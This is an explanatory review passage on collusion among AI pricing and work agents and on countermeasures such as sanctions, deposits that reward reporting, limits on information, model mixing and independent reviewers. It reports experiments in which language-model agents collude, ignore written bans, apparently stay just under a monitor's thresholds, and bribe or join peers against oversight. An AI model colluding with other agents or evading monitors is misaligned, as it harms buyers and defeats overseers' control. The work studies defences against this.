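Q-learning algorithms that have learned to collude with one partner can stop colluding when they get a new one. Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pairs of sellers in a market like the one Calvano and colleagues used. The pairs captured between 70 and 87 per cent of the possible gain from collusion. When the researchers then matched sellers from different pairs, profits fell to the competitive level on average, although nothing about the market had changed.

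Each seller had learned to respond to one particular rival. Two pairs could charge the same high price but punish cheating in different ways, so a seller from one pair might respond to its new rival's prices with a cut that its old rival would have treated as temporary. When strategies were fixed, collusion never recovered. When the sellers could keep learning, it largely returned, but Eschenbaum and colleagues doubt a firm could wait as many rounds as that took. Training had already taken over two million rounds on average.

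A Q-learning seller's arrangement is therefore specific to its partner, whereas a language model can remember a general lesson and apply it to any partner. The games differ as well as the agents, so this contrast may not come from the agents alone. Cahyono tested language models in a pricing game, but new sellers started with prices above the one that maximises joint profit. Replacing a seller disrupted the shared price without restoring competition.

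### Penalties that someone enforces

According to *Institutional AI*, a sanction deters collusion only if the loss it imposes, multiplied by the probability of detection, is at least as large as the gain from colluding. If collusion adds 20 to a firm's profit and a quarter of cases are detected, the sanction must cost the firm at least 80.

The paper tests enforcement on two language-model firms that choose how much of each of two products to make. The firms collude by dividing the products between them more than they would under competition. In one condition, the firms' instructions banned collusion. In another, a program monitored their output and could warn a firm, fine it 35 to 100 per cent of a round's profit, or suspend it. Firms also saw their status each round and could regain good standing. Each condition had 90 runs across six combinations of models.

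| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Average total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and firms running GPT-5 Mini divided the market more with the ban than without it. Sanctions worked much better, but the threat of a penalty was often not enough to change firms' behavior. The program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

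The program detected collusion partly by measuring how far each firm specialised and how far one firm dominated each product. The researchers used the same two measures to judge whether collusion had fallen. Firms may therefore have learned to stay under the program's thresholds rather than to compete, a risk the paper acknowledges. A detector that treats specialisation as suspicious could also penalise useful cooperation, since a team of agents should often divide its work by skill.

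*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) compared a warning with a penalty in the pricing market used by Fish and colleagues. The sellers were DeepSeek-V3.1 agents, and each condition had seven runs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the price that maximizes joint profit, sellers whose instructions stressed profitability averaged 0.57. A warning that someone was monitoring the market lowered this to 0.24, and a penalty on high prices lowered it to 0.08.

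Garra's sellers knew nothing about the penalty and saw only their reduced profit, yet the penalty worked better than Cahyono's, which was also unexplained. One likely reason is that Garra's penalty grew with the size and duration of the overcharge, so a seller could see its profit improve as it lowered its price. Garra's sellers also had 300 rounds to adjust, compared with four episodes in Cahyono's game.

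Penalties for AI agents can also fail because a company can copy, retrain or slightly change a penalised agent at almost no cost and present it as a new one. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) call this problem identity fluidity in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*. Banning an agent from a market therefore has little effect unless the ban also covers its successors. Idowu and colleagues also warn that harsh penalties may make agents avoid legitimate cooperation. They propose lower scores, loss of tools and exclusion as penalties, but most of these remain untested against collusion.

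### Deposits and rewards for reporting

Authorities have long rewarded cartel members for reporting each other. In 2016, the European Commission fined a group of truck makers 2.93 billion euros. Idowu and colleagues recount that one of them, MAN, escaped a fine of about 1.2 billion euros by revealing the cartel.

Leniency of this kind works partly by making colluders doubt each other. Suppose a colluder that stays silent earns 40 if its partner also stays silent, but is fined 100 if the partner reports. A colluder that reports escapes the fine and earns 0. If h is the probability that the partner reports, the expected payoff from silence is 40(1 − h) − 100h, or 40 − 140h. A colluder should therefore report once h exceeds 2/7, about 0.29. Paying 20 for a report lowers the threshold to 1/7, about 0.14.

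Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Secret*, built a version for AI agents that work in the physical world, such as robots. Every agent pays a deposit when it joins the system. If a colluder reports the group before any damage occurs, it receives the other members' deposits. With n colluders and a deposit of D, the reward is (n − 1) × D, so larger groups give each member more reason to report. The reporter must also pay a second deposit, which it loses if the accused agents don't then behave as it described.

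Idowu and colleagues point out that when rewards for reporting collusion come from outside the group, agents could take turns colluding and reporting to collect them. Liu and colleagues' scheme avoids this weakness because the rewards come from the group's own deposits, so agents who took turns would only be passing those deposits among themselves.

Liu and colleagues varied the deposit that language models risked losing in a simulation where each completed task paid 100. With no deposit, all the agents colluded. At the models' most predictable setting, Gemini agents stopped colluding at a deposit of 1,000, while DeepSeek agents needed 2,000. Removing the reward for reporting raised GPT agents' collusion rate from 53 to 67 per cent at a deposit of 500. Letting partners find out who had reported them raised DeepSeek agents' rate from 63 to 85 per cent at a deposit of 1,000.

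Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Liu and colleagues specified that one colluder would report when they measured how the scheme affected the system's work, so those runs can't show whether an agent would choose to report. They also say that agents under the scheme lost none of their usual accuracy on eight sets of test questions, but that result seems to depend on assuming that the deposits stop every attack before it starts.

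The same runs give a rare estimate of how much work a system can lose when collusion ends. When colluders deferred to one another to keep tasks within their group, the whole system completed 71.7 to 73.5 per cent of its tasks. Reporting returned this to the usual 70.5 per cent. The group had treated other agents unfairly but had also wasted less time. When pairs of colluders instead blocked other agents' way, completion fell to 62.3 per cent, so stopping them helped the system.

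Deposits also require agents that value money or something else they can lose. In a demonstration with two robot arms and a small robot car, one arm offered the car a share of its earnings to block the other arm. Once the agents learned about deposits and rewards, they said they wouldn't collude, and several looked for others to report. An agent working for a test score might not care about a deposit. The overseer would then have to offer a reward the agent does value, as in Tirole's model, where an agent has to gain more by reporting honestly than by staying silent.

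An agent also can't report collusion that it doesn't recognise. A Q-learning seller has no record of an agreement, only a table of estimated profits. Idowu and colleagues describe a proposal by Banerjee (2023) that doesn't depend on agents reporting collusion. A platform would guarantee the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, and pay only if rivals then cut theirs to punish it. If sellers believed the promise, they would race to cut prices and the platform would never have to pay. But the platform would have to distinguish punishment from ordinary competition, since rivals also lower their prices to win back customers.

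### Limiting what agents can see

Overseers can raise coordination costs by restricting information, without changing anyone's payoff. The European Commission did this with container shipping companies that had been publicly announcing future price rises. It made them stop publishing price intentions that didn't bind them, but imposed no fine. Idowu and colleagues propose similar limits for AI agents, such as delaying reports about competitors, releasing only averages, or giving each agent a different part of the data.

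Hiding a rival's prices lowered prices in the earlier experiments with language models, but Eschenbaum and colleagues found a case where it made high prices more durable. Their Q-learning sellers saw only their own last price. In some markets, mainly those with higher costs, these sellers still learned to charge high prices and kept doing so against a new rival. Their strategies were simpler and no longer depended on one partner's responses. Because such sellers can't punish price cuts, the high prices may come from incomplete learning rather than collusion, though buyers would pay too much either way.

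Restricting information hinders agents that are supposed to work together. Two agents that see different parts of a project will find it harder to agree on a bad plan, but also harder to notice each other's mistakes. In Cahyono's game, an extreme case, a narrow channel made honest checking impossible and helped cause the collusion. Idowu and colleagues add that limits on communication can make it harder for an agent to report what it has seen.

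### Mixing different models

Using models from different companies has not clearly reduced collusion in tests, although Idowu and colleagues recommend it because agents should then find it harder to predict one another. Without sanctions, mixed pairs in *Institutional AI* averaged 3.2 on a collusion scale from 0 to 4, compared with 3.0 for pairs of the same model. Lee's pricing markets also showed no clear benefit from mixing models.

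Cahyono's replacement experiments support the same conclusion. When a newcomer ran on a different model from the remaining colluder and the reward continued, collusion resumed within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs. The newcomer's tendencies had a large effect. DeepSeek newcomers joined in readily, while pairs of GPT-6-Luna and Gemini resumed colluding in fewer than half of their runs. Choosing a replacement model that is reluctant to collude may therefore prevent more collusion than simply choosing a different model.

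Mixing models may still help when a plan depends on agents making the same choice without communicating, since models from one family match each other's choices more often. That ability also helps with honest work, so a team of different models would have to spell out what copies of one model might understand from a few words.

### One participant that stays independent

One seller can sometimes break collusion among all the others by setting its own prices instead of leaving them to an AI agent. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) proves this for a market where the cheapest seller serves every customer, prices lie between 0 and 1, and supplying the product costs nothing. AI agents keep the price high until one seller's owner takes over the pricing. The owner learns to earn about as much as the best single fixed price would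 have earned, without planning around the agents' threats.

The proof uses the seller's own profit to limit how high prices can stay. Let c be what the independent seller earns per round. If the others' lowest price is above p in a share F of rounds, always charging p would earn p × F. The seller has learned to do at least about that well, so F can't be much more than c/p. Adding up this limit over all prices between 0 and 1 shows that the average price is at most about

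c × [1 + ln(1/c)].

If N sellers had been sharing the profit equally, each earned at most 1/N. Because the AI agents' strategies were in equilibrium, no seller could earn more than about 1/N by becoming independent. The average price can therefore be no higher than about (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 with ten sellers and 0.06 with a hundred, compared with a collusive price of 1. A similar limit holds if profits are unequal, as long as the independent seller had been earning no more than the median.

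If the seller with the highest profit becomes independent instead, prices may hardly fall, because the other sellers may have been threatening each other more than they threatened that seller. When several sellers are independent, which ones they are no longer matters. Three bring the price down to at most about 0.41, and five to 0.09.

The result assumes that the AI agents keep their existing strategies. Collina and colleagues also show that if the agents notice the independent seller and adapt to it, the price can stay close to 1 no matter how many sellers there are. Language-model agents can adapt during a conversation, so this exception could easily apply to them.

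Garra tested a related idea by adding a third seller whose prices varied at random around the original competitive price. The language-model sellers then charged less than the competitive benchmark for the new market in all 14 runs. Ordinary competition caused part of this drop, because the third seller also took customers. Prices that low may drive out sellers that buyers would want to keep, and an overseer can't always add a real competitor to a market.

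For agents that check each other's work, the equivalent would be an independent reviewer whose approval the group needs. Cahyono's newcomers served as such reviewers when there was no reward for accepting, and they stopped every pair from colluding. When the reward continued, many of them joined the collusion. A reviewer therefore needs a reward that doesn't depend on agreeing with the others. Hiding the others' messages from the reviewer would protect its independence, but would also withhold information that could help it find real faults.
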